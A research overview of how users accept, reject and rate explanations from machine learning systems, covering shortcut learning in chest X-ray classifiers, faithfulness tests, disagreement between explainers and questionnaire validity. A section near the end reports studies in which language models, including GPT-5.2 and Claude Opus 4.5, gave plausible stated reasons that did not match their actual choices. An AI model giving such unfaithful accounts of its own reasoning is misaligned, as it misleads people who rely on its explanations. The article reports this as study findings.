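# User feedback on explanations from machine learning systems: accepting, rejecting and rating local and global explanations

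## What does it mean to accept, reject or rate an explanation?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that tries to show people why an automated system produced a given output. The model is the system that makes the prediction or decision. The explainer, which some authors call an XAI engine, is the method or software that produces an account of the model. Two groups read these accounts. End users, such as patients or loan applicants, receive the output and have to act on it. Domain experts know a subject, such as radiology or lending, well enough to form their own opinion of the case.

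Users can judge an explanation by accepting it, rejecting it or giving it a score. Software can record these responses, but how developers can sensibly use them depends on what the user meant, which is often unclear. A thumbs-down could mean that the user thought the decision was wrong, the reason for it was bad, the wording was confusing, or the explanation was unhelpful.

### A right diagnosis with a wrong reason

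Suppose a hospital uses a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to read chest X-rays. For one patient, the classifier reports pneumonia. The explainer overlays a heatmap on the X-ray, and the bright area falls on a small marker that the hospital's technicians place in the corner, with almost nothing over the lungs. A radiologist sees pneumonia in the X-ray and responds that the diagnosis is right but the reason is wrong. This response is a weak acceptance, which means agreeing with the model's output but rejecting the reason given for it. The patient, who cannot read an X-ray, might say only whether the heatmap helped.

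The case has a real basis in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital were labelled as pneumonia, against about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by hospital therefore scored 0.861 on the combined data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A separate network, trained to name the hospital, identified 99.95% of the NIH images, and its heatmaps highlighted a metal token in the corner of the film. These heatmaps do not prove that the pneumonia model used the token, though Zech and colleagues warn that models can use such cues to predict disease indirectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts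 over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee applied explanation methods to the disease classifiers themselves and found that the classifiers relied on confounding factors, features that happen to accompany the disease in the training data, rather than signs of illness.

The heatmap in the invented case is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each part of the input (a word, a pixel, a column of a table) contributed to the output. Two widely used attribution methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to the complicated one's behaviour around a single case, and SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over the possible combinations of features. An explainer could also present the same diagnosis as a rule, such as "if the marker is present and the lung is cloudy, report pneumonia". Or it could give a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have to change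 in the input for the output to change, such as "without the marker, the model would have reported no pneumonia".

The 2022 survey *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* also covers explanations that point to influential training examples and explanations that use concepts, such as fluid in the lung. According to the survey, the kind of explanation shown helps determine what feedback a person can give. A radiologist can circle a patch on a heatmap or delete a condition from a rule, but neither kind of feedback is easy to give on the other kind of explanation.

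Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one decision, as the heatmap does for this patient's film, while a global explanation accounts for the model's overall behaviour. *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (2020) describes the usual way to produce a global explanation, which is to fit a small, readable model, such as a rule set, to the behaviour of the complicated one and show people the readable version. A radiologist who rejects a global rule about markers is rejecting a policy for every film, including future ones.

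### Where a verdict sits among human inputs

*Talking Back*, a 2025 workshop paper by Dix, Turchi and colleagues, lists the ways people pass knowledge to an AI system. It treats the first four in the table as common and the other four as less common. The right-hand column illustrates each one with the invented X-ray case.

| Input | What the person does | In the X-ray case |
|---|---|---|
| Example data | Supplies cases or picks them out | Uploads films from the ward |
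| Labelling | Gives the right answer for a case | Marks a film "pneumonia" |
| Relevance or quality feedback | Gives an output stars or a thumbs-up | Gives the report four stars |
| Implicit sensing | Works as usual while the system records clicks, purchases or sensor readings | Opens some reports at once and skips others |
| Confirming or rejecting rules | Says yes or no to a rule the system has inferred | Rejects "marker present, therefore pneumonia" |
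| Editing rules | Rewrites part of a rule | Deletes the marker condition |
| Confirming explanations | Accepts, rejects or rates an account of a model too obscure to read directly | Responds "right diagnosis, wrong reason" |
| Editing explanations | Changes the account itself | Strikes out the marker and outlines the cloudy patch of lung |

Suppose the radiologist could only supply labels. The model already gave the correct label for this film, "pneumonia", so training on that label would give it no reason to stop using the marker. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) observed something similar in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*. An attention head is a component that gives more weight to some parts of an image than to others. One head in the image model they studied concentrated on text in the corner of 123 out of 200 chest X-rays. After they retrained every layer of the model on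 labelled films, the head still concentrated on the corner in 121 of those 123 images. They think this happened because the text correlated with how common the disease was at each institution, so it remained a helpful cue and training on the labels never penalised its use.

A label records only whether the diagnosis was right. A verdict on the explanation supplies the missing information because the radiologist judges the reason separately from the diagnosis. The radiologist can reject the reason while keeping the diagnosis. If the heatmap highlights a cloudy patch that turns out to be an old scar, the radiologist can also reject the diagnosis but still consider the patch a fair place to look.

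A rejection alone doesn't identify which part of the explanation was wrong or what should replace it, whereas an edit does. Dix and colleagues cite methods in which a person marks the input variables that the model wrongly relies on. Methods that retrain a model on such corrections are called explanatory interactive learning. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) similarly distinguishes users who inspect explanations from users who correct them. However, correcting an explanation demands more of people than rejecting it. The patient can say that the heatmap didn't help but doesn't know which area it should have highlighted.

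### Query-by-Browsing

The early database tool Query-by-Browsing shows how much the form of the response matters. In *Query-by-Browsing*, Dix traces the idea to a 1991 talk and a 1992 book chapter about the danger of gender, ethnic and social bias in learning systems whose workings nobody can see. Dix and Patrick (1994) described a working prototype in *Query by Browsing*. The user scrolls through a table of records, ticking some they want and crossing some they don't. A learning algorithm then builds a decision tree, choosing at each step the yes-or-no test that best separates the ticked records from the crossed ones. The system turns the tree into a written database query, such as "department is Accounts and salary is over 15,000", and shows it beside the table with the matching records highlighted.

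Dix and Patrick wanted both displays because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Highlighted rows alone may not show whether the threshold is 15,000 or 15,500. The written query gives the exact threshold, but people get confused by its "and", "or" and "not", and looking at a few rows can clear up the confusion. The design also depends on people needing much less skill to recognise a correct query than to write one. In the current version, moving the mouse over a row shows the chain of tests that selected or excluded it, adding a local explanation to the global one.

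The 1994 prototype let the user respond to an inferred query in four ways: accept it with "yes", reject it with "no", answer "yes but ..." to add that it selected too many or too few records, or ignore it and carry on ticking and crossing. Dix and Patrick found the "no" button particularly troublesome because it doesn't indicate what is wrong. The system could only avoid showing that exact query again. Since the algorithm always built the same tree from the same examples, it kept producing the rejected query until the user happened to mark a record that contradicted it. Dix and Patrick suggested leaving the wrong query's highlighting in place, so that the user could see which records to mark, or adding some randomness to the algorithm so that it would find a different tree.

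"Yes but ..." is more informative than "no" because it gives the direction of the error. Editing is more informative still. Dix and Patrick noted that a user who wants a slightly different salary threshold could type the new figure instead of hunting for records that would force the algorithm to the right value. *Query-by-Browsing has user explanations* (Dix, 2025) describes a version that also lets people mark a whole column as important or to be ignored, or mark a single cell as important or unimportant for that one record. In the demonstration, the user greyed out a cell containing the name "Tom", which the system's query had used, and the new query no longer used it. Greying out a cell makes tests on its column less likely but doesn't forbid them, so a new query may still use that column.

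In Query-by-Browsing, the query on the screen is the model that selects the records, so a user who rejects the query rejects the model. The X-ray classifier is too complicated to print out, so separate software, the explainer, produces the heatmap. A verdict on the heatmap could therefore go to the developers of either the classifier or the explainer.

### Relevance feedback

Dix and colleagues propose that a verdict can serve as relevance feedback for the explainer. The term comes from document search, where it means users' judgments of a system's results, which are used to improve the next results. Harman, in *Relevance Feedback and Other Query Modification Techniques*, traces the early experiments to work that Rocchio published in 1965 and to SMART, an early retrieval system. According to the Stanford NLP Group's *Relevance feedback and pseudo relevance feedback*, the method is based on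 the idea that people who don't know a collection find it hard to write a good query but easy to judge a particular document. So the user types a rough query and marks some results as relevant, and the software rewrites the query.

Salton and Buckley (1990), in *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback*, give an example with two search terms, "retrieval" and "information". The software represents each query or document as a pair of weights, one for each term. The first query has the weights (0.7, 0.3), so it favours "retrieval". The user marks as relevant a document on information science with the weights (0.2, 0.8). Averaging the two pairs gives a new query of (0.45, 0.55), which is closer to that document and should retrieve more documents like it.

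Rocchio's general formula also uses the documents that the user judged not relevant:

new query = α × old query + β × average of the relevant documents − γ × average of the non-relevant documents

The three multipliers set how much each part counts. The Stanford NLP Group's *The Rocchio (1971) algorithm* suggests 1 for α, 0.75 for β and 0.15 for γ, because positive feedback has proved much more valuable than negative feedback. Many systems set γ to zero, which means they ignore rejections. However, Harman reports that some queries in Ide's 1969 experiments did better with negative feedback included.

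Feedback on a heatmap can work like feedback on a document in search. The patient could not specify the ideal explanation in advance but can say whether this one helped, and next time the explainer might highlight fewer regions or offer a sentence instead of a picture. Rejections are probably as weak a guide here as they are in search, because a rejection leaves nearly every alternative open and doesn't give the software an example to move towards, as an acceptance would.

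In search, a document's relevance doesn't depend on its accuracy, so a document full of mistakes can still be relevant. Ratings of explanations have a similar limit. An explainer that adjusts itself to ratings in this way learns what its readers find helpful, but a separate method is needed to keep it faithful to the model.

### The assumption that the explainer is correct

Dix and colleagues write that when a user rejects an explanation, the question is mainly whether it is comprehensible or useful. They leave it to the explainer to make sure that the explanation matches the model's behaviour, since "one presumes that the XAI engine ensures this". The paper does not test that assumption, but the division of labour makes sense. The patient and the radiologist see only the picture, so they can't easily check it against the workings of the model, and developers have technical tests of correctness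 for that purpose.

Recent work on chest X-rays gives reason to question the assumption. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) ran three explanation methods on the same classifiers and measured how strongly each concentrated its highlighting on the chest. For one of the classifiers, LIME's scores agreed only weakly with those of the other two methods (correlations between 0.063 and 0.454, where 1 is perfect agreement). A reader's verdict might therefore depend on which explanation method the hospital used.

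Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off the attention head that concentrated on corner text in a classifier trained to diagnose chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed for 5% of the images, and no more often when the head had concentrated on the corner than when it had not. Switching off two more heads raised this to 10%, again with no difference between the groups. They conclude that other components carry the same information, but the results would look much the same if the text had little influence on these diagnoses. In either case, a bright patch over a marker does not prove that the marker drove the output.

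The radiologist's "wrong reason" could be a fault in the model or in the explainer, and the heatmap looks the same in both cases. If the explainer is correct, the model used the marker, and the remedy is to retrain it. If the explainer is wrong, the model may have read the lungs properly, and the remedy is a better explainer.

The expert's verdict also fits awkwardly into the scheme that Dix and colleagues propose. Their own example is an expert who agrees with the output but objects that "this is not the right reason for it", which is a complaint about the soundness of the reason. In the X-ray case, the radiologist will still reject the heatmap even if it is easy to understand and very useful as a warning. Dix and colleagues acknowledge this later in the paper, where they expect expert feedback to include a judgment of an explanation's accuracy and appropriateness, and novice feedback to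 cover only accessibility and satisfaction. If so, the same reject button would collect different judgments from experts and novices.

*Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), a user study, offers weak evidence of such a split. Novices rated explanations more favourably overall, while experts were more critical of their detail and completeness. The overall difference was not statistically significant at the conventional 0.05 threshold (p = 0.082).

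## How can an explanation be correct about the model and still be unclear or useless?

Even if the heatmap in the X-ray case correctly shows that the classifier used the marker, the radiologist can find it absurd and the patient can learn nothing from it. A single star rating combines at least four properties of an explanation. Correctness, which many papers call faithfulness or fidelity, is how accurately the explanation reflects what drives the model. Plausibility is how reasonable it seems to a person, whether or not it is correct. Comprehensibility is how easily the intended reader can understand it, and usefulness is how much it helps that reader with their task.

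### Explanations that have one property and lack another

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers often confuse correctness with plausibility, and that this is dangerous. Some developers train an explainer on reasons that people wrote. Its explanations sound like a person's, but nothing in the training ties them to how the model works. A judge might read such an explanation beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, mistake it for the model's actual reasoning, and rely on a prediction that the model made on a quite different basis.

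Jacovi and Goldberg also invented an explainer that is useful but entirely incorrect. It highlights random content words when the model classifies a text correctly and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Readers find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they trust the model more often when it is right and make better decisions. Better decisions don't prove that an explanation is correct, because these highlights don't show which words the model used.

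A correct explanation can also be clear but implausible. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) gives the example of a classifier that tells bees from flies partly by the flowers in the picture. People shown a heatmap over the flower can't tell what it is meant to point out. When a line of text names the flower, they understand the reason and can see that it is a bad one.

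A printout of every numerical weight in the X-ray classifier would be a correct explanation, but no radiologist could understand it. Even a clear explanation is useful only for some decisions. The patient might understand that the classifier used the marker and still not know whether to take antibiotics, while the same fact could be enough for the hospital to decide whether to keep the software. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* therefore asks anyone who proposes an explanation method to name the task it should improve and describe how people will use the explanation for it. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), readers learn little about a model from common local explanations unless they can assume that the model is fairly simple or robust.

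### Measuring correctness without users

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not judge whether an explanation is correct about the model, because anyone who understood the model would not need an explanation. Researchers instead use computational tests, most commonly perturbation tests, in which a tester changes the input and observes the output.

Suppose the classifier gives the film a 0.90 probability of pneumonia and the heatmap ranks the marker highest. The tester covers the marker and the probability falls to 0.40. Next, the tester uncovers the marker and covers everything else, and the probability is 0.80. These two results give two standard scores:

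comprehensiveness = score for the whole input − score without the highlighted features = 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50

sufficiency = score for the whole input − score with only the highlighted features = 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10

The desirable results are high comprehensiveness, which means the model needed the highlighted features, and low sufficiency, which means those features alone nearly produce the output. The tester should also cover a random patch of the same size. If that lowers the probability only to 0.88, little of the fall to 0.40 came from simply covering part of the film.

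Overlap tests measure how much of the highlighting falls on features that the tester already knows to be important. Researchers usually need artificial data for this, in which they plant the signal themselves. Even then, an accurate model may reach the answer in some other way, as Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, an experiment on how correctness affects understanding.

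With medical images, researchers often use a doctor's outline of the disease in place of a planted signal. The outline marks the region the model ought to use, so overlap with it is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested the difference on 3,064 brain scans. They trained one tumour classifier in the ordinary way and another with an added objective favouring heatmaps that stay consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The brightest point of the heatmap fell inside the radiologists' outline for 27% of scans with the first classifier and 36% with the second.

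The perturbation tests, by contrast, gave mixed results. One test restores pixels in order of their highlighting and checks how soon the model's score recovers. The new heatmaps did better on it, scoring 0.78 against 0.73 for the old ones (higher is better). Another test removes pixels in the same order, and there the new heatmaps did worse, scoring 0.41 against 0.36 (lower is better). A test that removes whole regions gave 0.57 for both. These differences are small and come from a single random seed, so they don't establish that correctness got worse, but they also don't support the idea that it improved along with the overlap. Earlier work had also shown that a model can predict the tumour type in this dataset from parts of the image outside the tumour, so a correct heatmap might partly highlight areas outside the outline.

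### Why the tests disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a small example in which three tests each prefer a different explanation. A model gives a score of 20 to an input with four features, here called A to D. Removing A alone lowers the score by 12, removing B by 3, C by 2 and D by 1. Two of the tests use only the two features that each explanation ranks highest. The third, infidelity, compares the number attached to each feature with the drop in score when that feature is removed, and averages the squared errors, so lower is better.

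| Numbers given to A, B, C, D | Two highest | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The explanation in the top row gives the correct drop in score for every feature, so its infidelity is zero. But A and B alone produce a score of only 1, which gives the worst sufficiency in the table (20 − 1 = 19). C and D look best on comprehensiveness for the same reason, since removing them leaves only A and B. The features work in combination, and one list of four numbers can't describe every combination.

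Shanklin and colleagues think such conflicts arise because an attribution can mean more than one thing. A highlight on A could mean that the score would fall without A, or that A is enough to produce the score. Someone has to choose a reading before the attribution can be tested, and the choice depends on what the explanation is for. Their case study is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. Under the official interpretation of the rules, the reasons in the notice must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but lenders can choose those reasons by more than one method. One purpose of the notice is to help applicants see where they fell short, which seems to favour testing what would change the score. A regulator looking for discrimination, however, might want to know about every factor the model used.

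Perturbation tests also have a more practical weakness. A film with half its area covered is unlike any image in the classifier's training data, so the score may fall simply because the image is unusual.

### Why explainers disagree about one decision

Different explainers can also give different scores for the same decision. Suppose a classifier reports pneumonia if an X-ray contains either a marker or a cloudy patch, and this X-ray has both. An explainer that removes one feature at a time gives both a score of 0, because the output stays the same as long as the other feature is there. SHAP averages each feature's effect over both orders in which they can be added. The first feature added raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. Both calculations are right, but a radiologist would get a very different impression from each.

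According to *GRANITE* (2026), this sort of interaction between features is one of two main sources of disagreement, and correlation is the other. If the marker usually accompanies a certain type of scanner, some methods will attribute the marker's effect to the scanner and others won't.

Methods such as LIME also require a choice of neighbourhood, the area around the case that their simple model has to fit. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves that a close fit in one neighbourhood never guarantees a close fit elsewhere. For any such explanation, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least as big as the lowest maximum error that any explanation of that type could achieve over all inputs.

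These disagreements are common in practice. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explainers, and 21 had often run into them. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another. The researchers then compared six explainers. On a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of explainers gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked the image regions almost identically (a correlation of 0.90), whereas two methods that score individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

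When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they resolved such conflicts, in 86% of the responses they either described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know. *XALIGN* (2026) more sensibly advises treating disagreement as a sign that the case needs a closer look before anyone accepts an explanation or acts on the prediction.

### Testing the explainer

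Dix and colleagues presume that the explainer guarantees correctness, but some popular explainers fail a basic check. If a heatmap reflects what a model has learnt, scrambling the model's learnt weights should change the heatmap. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), an influential study tried this on methods that use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel. Many of these methods produced heatmaps that were insensitive to the scrambling. The survey also describes Fake-CAM, a clearly incorrect way of making heatmaps that can outscore leading methods on existing tests of correctness, so a good score on these tests is also a weak guarantee that an explanation is correct.

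Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even when designers call a model inherently interpretable, meaning that the explanation is part of the model itself, somebody still has to verify that claim. They also call perfect correctness a "unicorn", because an explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. They would rather ask how correct an explainer is for a given model, task and kind of input. On that view, developers can presume that an explanation is correct only where somebody has tested the explainer, and only to the degree that it passed.

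### Four causes of a rejection

The radiologist rejects the heatmap over the marker because it accurately shows what a bad model is doing. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes the same flaw in automatic measures of plausibility, which give unfairly low scores to correct explanations of models that work in odd ways. If developers treat the rejection as a complaint about the explainer and adjust it to highlight lungs, the classifier will keep using the marker and nobody will see that it does.

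Before anyone acts on a rejection, they need to know which of four causes lies behind it.

| Cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model relies on the wrong thing | Change the marker on many films, and change random patches of the same size for comparison. The marker has a clearly larger effect on the output. | Retrain the model |
| The explainer misreports the model | Run the same comparison. The marker has no more effect than a random patch, even when the tester also changes other features that carry the same information. | Repair or replace the explainer |
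| The explanation is hard to read | Ask the user what the explanation means, then show the same content in another form. The user had misread it, or now withdraws the objection. | Change the presentation |
| The user is mistaken | Compare the objection with independent evidence, such as a laboratory test or a second expert who has not seen the model's output. The evidence contradicts the user. | Keep the model and explain the evidence to the user |

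It makes sense to check the reading first, because this takes little effort and the other checks are pointless if the radiologist and the developers interpret the bright patch differently. A single rejection can also have more than one cause.

DeGrave and colleagues made the comparison in the first row on their COVID-19 classifiers. They took a positive and a negative film and swapped the markers that show the left or right side of the body. Inserting the marker style more common on positive films raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. This is stronger evidence than any heatmap because it shows directly that the markers influenced the output.

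A negative result is harder to interpret because the model may get the same information from other features, as Muhumuza and Kalenzi suspected of their classifier. In the second row, the tester therefore changes other features as well before attributing the result to the explainer.

Deciding whether the user is mistaken takes evidence from outside the model. Testing the classifier on films from another hospital helps, since a cue that works only locally will fail there. The classifiers that DeGrave and colleagues trained lost half of their predictive performance in such tests. But some shortcuts still work at a new hospital, as the patient's position did in their data, so good results there would not prove the radiologist wrong.

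### Should explanations be plausible?

Researchers often judge explainers by plausibility, meaning whether their explanations match what people expect. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* reports that, of 181 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explainer and evaluated it with numbers, 68 used plausibility, more than any other criterion. It compares an explainer to a telescope, whose quality doesn't depend on whether the astronomer expected to see what it shows. A plausibility score also mixes the quality of the model with the effect of the explainer. If a heatmap highlights the lungs, the model may be good, the explainer may make the model look better than it is, or both.

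The more serious objection is that if developers make a model's explanations more plausible without changing the model, its wrong predictions will also come with more convincing explanations. In an earlier study of two medical imaging tasks, explanations for correct and incorrect predictions did not differ statistically in plausibility, so a plausible heatmap gave doctors no assurance that the model was right. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats pursuing plausibility as an ethical issue.

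A correct explanation can still be unclear or useless if people can't relate to it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which draws on the social sciences, reports that people value simplicity, generality and coherence in an explanation, as well as whether it gives the most likely cause. *ExSum* (2022) argues that being close to human expectations makes explanations easy to understand, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025) keeps plausibility among its criteria because it helps people accept and interpret explanations.

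This reply works best when several explanations are about equally correct, because choosing the most familiar one then does no harm. It doesn't help with the marker, because any correct explanation of that diagnosis will look wrong to a radiologist, and selecting for plausibility would favor incorrect ones. The bee example also suggests that clearer wording can make an explanation comprehensible without making it plausible. Plausibility also varies with the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that medical jargon may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning in it.

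### Language models' stated reasons

Language models can explain their own answers, and people usually find these explanations very plausible. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found them persuasive even when the answer was wrong. It is harder to establish whether the stated reasons match what drives the answers, because ordinary perturbation tests work badly on language models. A model can give different answers when asked the same question twice. Deleting a comma can also change its answer, and deleting every emotional word from a review may not change how it classifies the review's sentiment.

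Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoided artificial edits by using pairs of similar real cases, such as two patients whose records differed in at most two features. One language model answered the first case and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted what it would do with the second case, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. This is a form of forward simulation, a test in which an observer predicts the model's output. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

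normalised gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictions were 70% accurate without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain would be 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations that other models wrote for the same answers helped less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. But the test is indirect, because an explanation could improve predictions without describing the process that produced the answer.

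Other results vary with the kind of explanation. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit an input so that their own answer would change, and their success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues saw a similar trend in two families of models but no clear trend among leading commercial models. Models' reports about their own internal states look less reliable. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), rewording a situation changed those reports even though the functional state stayed the same.

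Plausibility and correctness may rise together as models improve. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between them, though the sample was small and a language model, GPT-4o, judged plausibility. In the counterfactual study, the larger models also gave explanations that were more correct and closer to human reasons.

That average is little help to someone judging a single explanation. Between 6% and 15% of the explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested misled all five predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue straight, killing four men, and swerving, killing four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved. Mayne and colleagues took only one answer per case, so chance may account for some of these reversals, but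 Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma. The stated principle was clear and plausible, and a reader who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to reject it.

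## How are judgments of explanations collected, and from whom?

Researchers collect judgments of explanations with anything from a thumbs-down button to an hour-long interview, and the method limits what they can learn. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles on user studies and counted 126 quantitative measurements. The most common were of usefulness and accuracy (14 each), followed by satisfaction and understandability (10 each). The accuracy group included questions about whether an explanation seemed reasonable or acceptable, which are closer to measuring plausibility than correctness. Only 13 of the 126 measurements recorded behavior, such as clicks on an explanation or time spent on it. Most of the others relied on self-reports.

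| Method | What the person does | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject button | Clicks one of two buttons | What was wrong, and how badly |
| Star or Likert rating | Gives a score, or picks a point between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree" | The reason, and how strict this person usually is |
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two explanations | Whether either was any good |
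| Ranking | Puts several explanations in order | How far apart they were |
| Free-text comment | Describes the problem in their own words | A number that researchers can compare across people |
| Multi-item questionnaire | Rates several statements about the explanation | Any problem that the statements don't cover |
| Behaviour log | Uses the system as usual | Whether a long look meant interest or confusion |

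A ranking of four explanations contains six pairwise choices, so software can learn more from it than from a single choice. Comments are slow to analyse, but people can use them to raise problems that nobody thought to ask about.

### Ratings and forced choices

In an early rating study, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000) tested 21 kinds of explanation for film recommendations. According to *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026), participants read an explanation and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to see the film. Explanations based on the ratings of similar users did best. Those that cited a feature of the film, such as an actor or an award, did slightly worse, and statistical explanations did worst. Average scores for the six kinds that the original paper described in detail ranged from 3.94 to 5.25. Since the question was about the film, a high score shows that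 an explanation was persuasive, not that participants understood it.

Averaging such scores assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. Holzinger and colleagues warn in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (2019) that they may not be. The answers have a meaningful order, but the gap in feeling between "strongly disagree" and "disagree" need not match the gap between other neighbouring answers.

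People also use the same scale differently. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, while comparing two ways of choosing the features that a model's explanations mention. They trained two models on each of two datasets, one about customers leaving a telecoms company and one about the physical signs of smoking. One model used the five most informative features, and the other used five informative features that people had also rated as easy to understand. In the smoking data, the second method replaced a liver enzyme and serum creatinine with age and weight.

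Fifty-nine people rated the explanations one at a time on a ten-item questionnaire, with totals from 10 to 50. The easier explanations scored 1.03 points higher than the harder ones for the telecoms data and 0.08 points higher for the smoking data, but neither difference was statistically significant. Another 60 people saw the two versions side by side and chose the one they understood better. They chose the easier version in 185 of 300 comparisons for the telecoms data and 200 of 300 for the smoking data, both significantly more often than chance.

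Differences in how strictly people rate help explain the contrast. Once the type of explanation was taken into account, differences between raters explained 55% of the remaining variation in questionnaire scores for the telecoms data and 80% for the smoking data. This is a serious problem for a product that compares average star ratings from different users, because one explanation may have had stricter raters. Choices between two explanations are less affected by strictness, because even a strict rater has to pick one.

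However, the experiment doesn't prove that choices are the better method. The questionnaire covered several qualities, whereas the choice covered only understanding, and each person in the choice group judged more pairs. Nobody had formally validated the questionnaire. A forced choice also exaggerates small differences, because everyone will choose the improved version if they all notice the same trivial improvement.

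### Questionnaires and their validation

A questionnaire is valid if its scores reflect the quality it is supposed to measure. The two most common questionnaires in this field have less evidence that they are valid than you would expect from how widely they are used.

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues introduced the Explanation Satisfaction Scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). People rate its eight statements after using a system and seeing its explanations. *Explaining AI Without Code* used a version in which participants rated whether the explanations "contain sufficient details", "appear complete to me" and "are useful for the intended goals". To test the original scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked eight students and junior researchers to rate deliberately good and bad explanations of things such as how cruise control works. Hoffman and colleagues concluded from this test and an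 earlier check of the items' content that the scale was valid. But eight people is a very small sample, and developers usually need to compare two competent explanations, which is harder than telling a good one from a bad one.

Later studies often report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer the items. Researchers usually accept values above 0.7, and the scale reached 0.74 in *Explaining AI Without Code*. But a high alpha doesn't show what the items measure, because people who tick "agree" for every item out of politeness also answer consistently. Researchers also change the wording of items. One item in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reads "Through the explanation, I know how the machine learner works", while the equivalent in *Explaining AI Without Code* refers to "the trained model". These changes are small, but validating one version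 doesn't automatically validate another.

Holzinger and colleagues introduced the System Causability Scale in 2019. Its ten statements cover the interface as well as the explanation. An adapted version in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* includes "I could change the level of detail on demand" and "I did not need support to understand the explanations". A printed heatmap would therefore score lower because the radiologist can't change its level of detail, even if they understood it at once.

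Holzinger and colleagues wanted a quick tool, so they modelled it on the System Usability Scale, an older questionnaire for industrial systems, and published it while still working on an evaluation in medicine. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) criticizes both scales for putting brevity ahead of absolute validity. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, checked an Italian version more thoroughly. They had the items translated into Italian and back, calculated how relevant the items were to the topic, and interviewed typical users about the questions. These steps show that the questions are clear and relevant, but not that better explanations get higher scores.

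The Feature Understandability Scale has had more thorough statistical validation, but it only measures how well people say they understand each input to the model, such as "serum creatinine". People give these ratings before any explanation exists, so that developers can avoid obscure inputs. When Rossberg and colleagues used the scale, each input received about 30 ratings, and the averages all fell between 2.94 and 4.52. The researchers suspect that some people overestimated their understanding or didn't want to admit to gaps in it, a risk with any self-rating scale.

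### What an overall score hides

Suppose three radiologists rate the X-ray explanation from 1 to 5 on three qualities, and the software stores only the average.

| Radiologist | Clarity | Completeness | Relevance | Average | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | "I can't tell what the colours mean." |
| B | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | "It leaves out the patient's age, which the model also used." |
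| C | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | "I wanted to know why it ruled out a tumour." |

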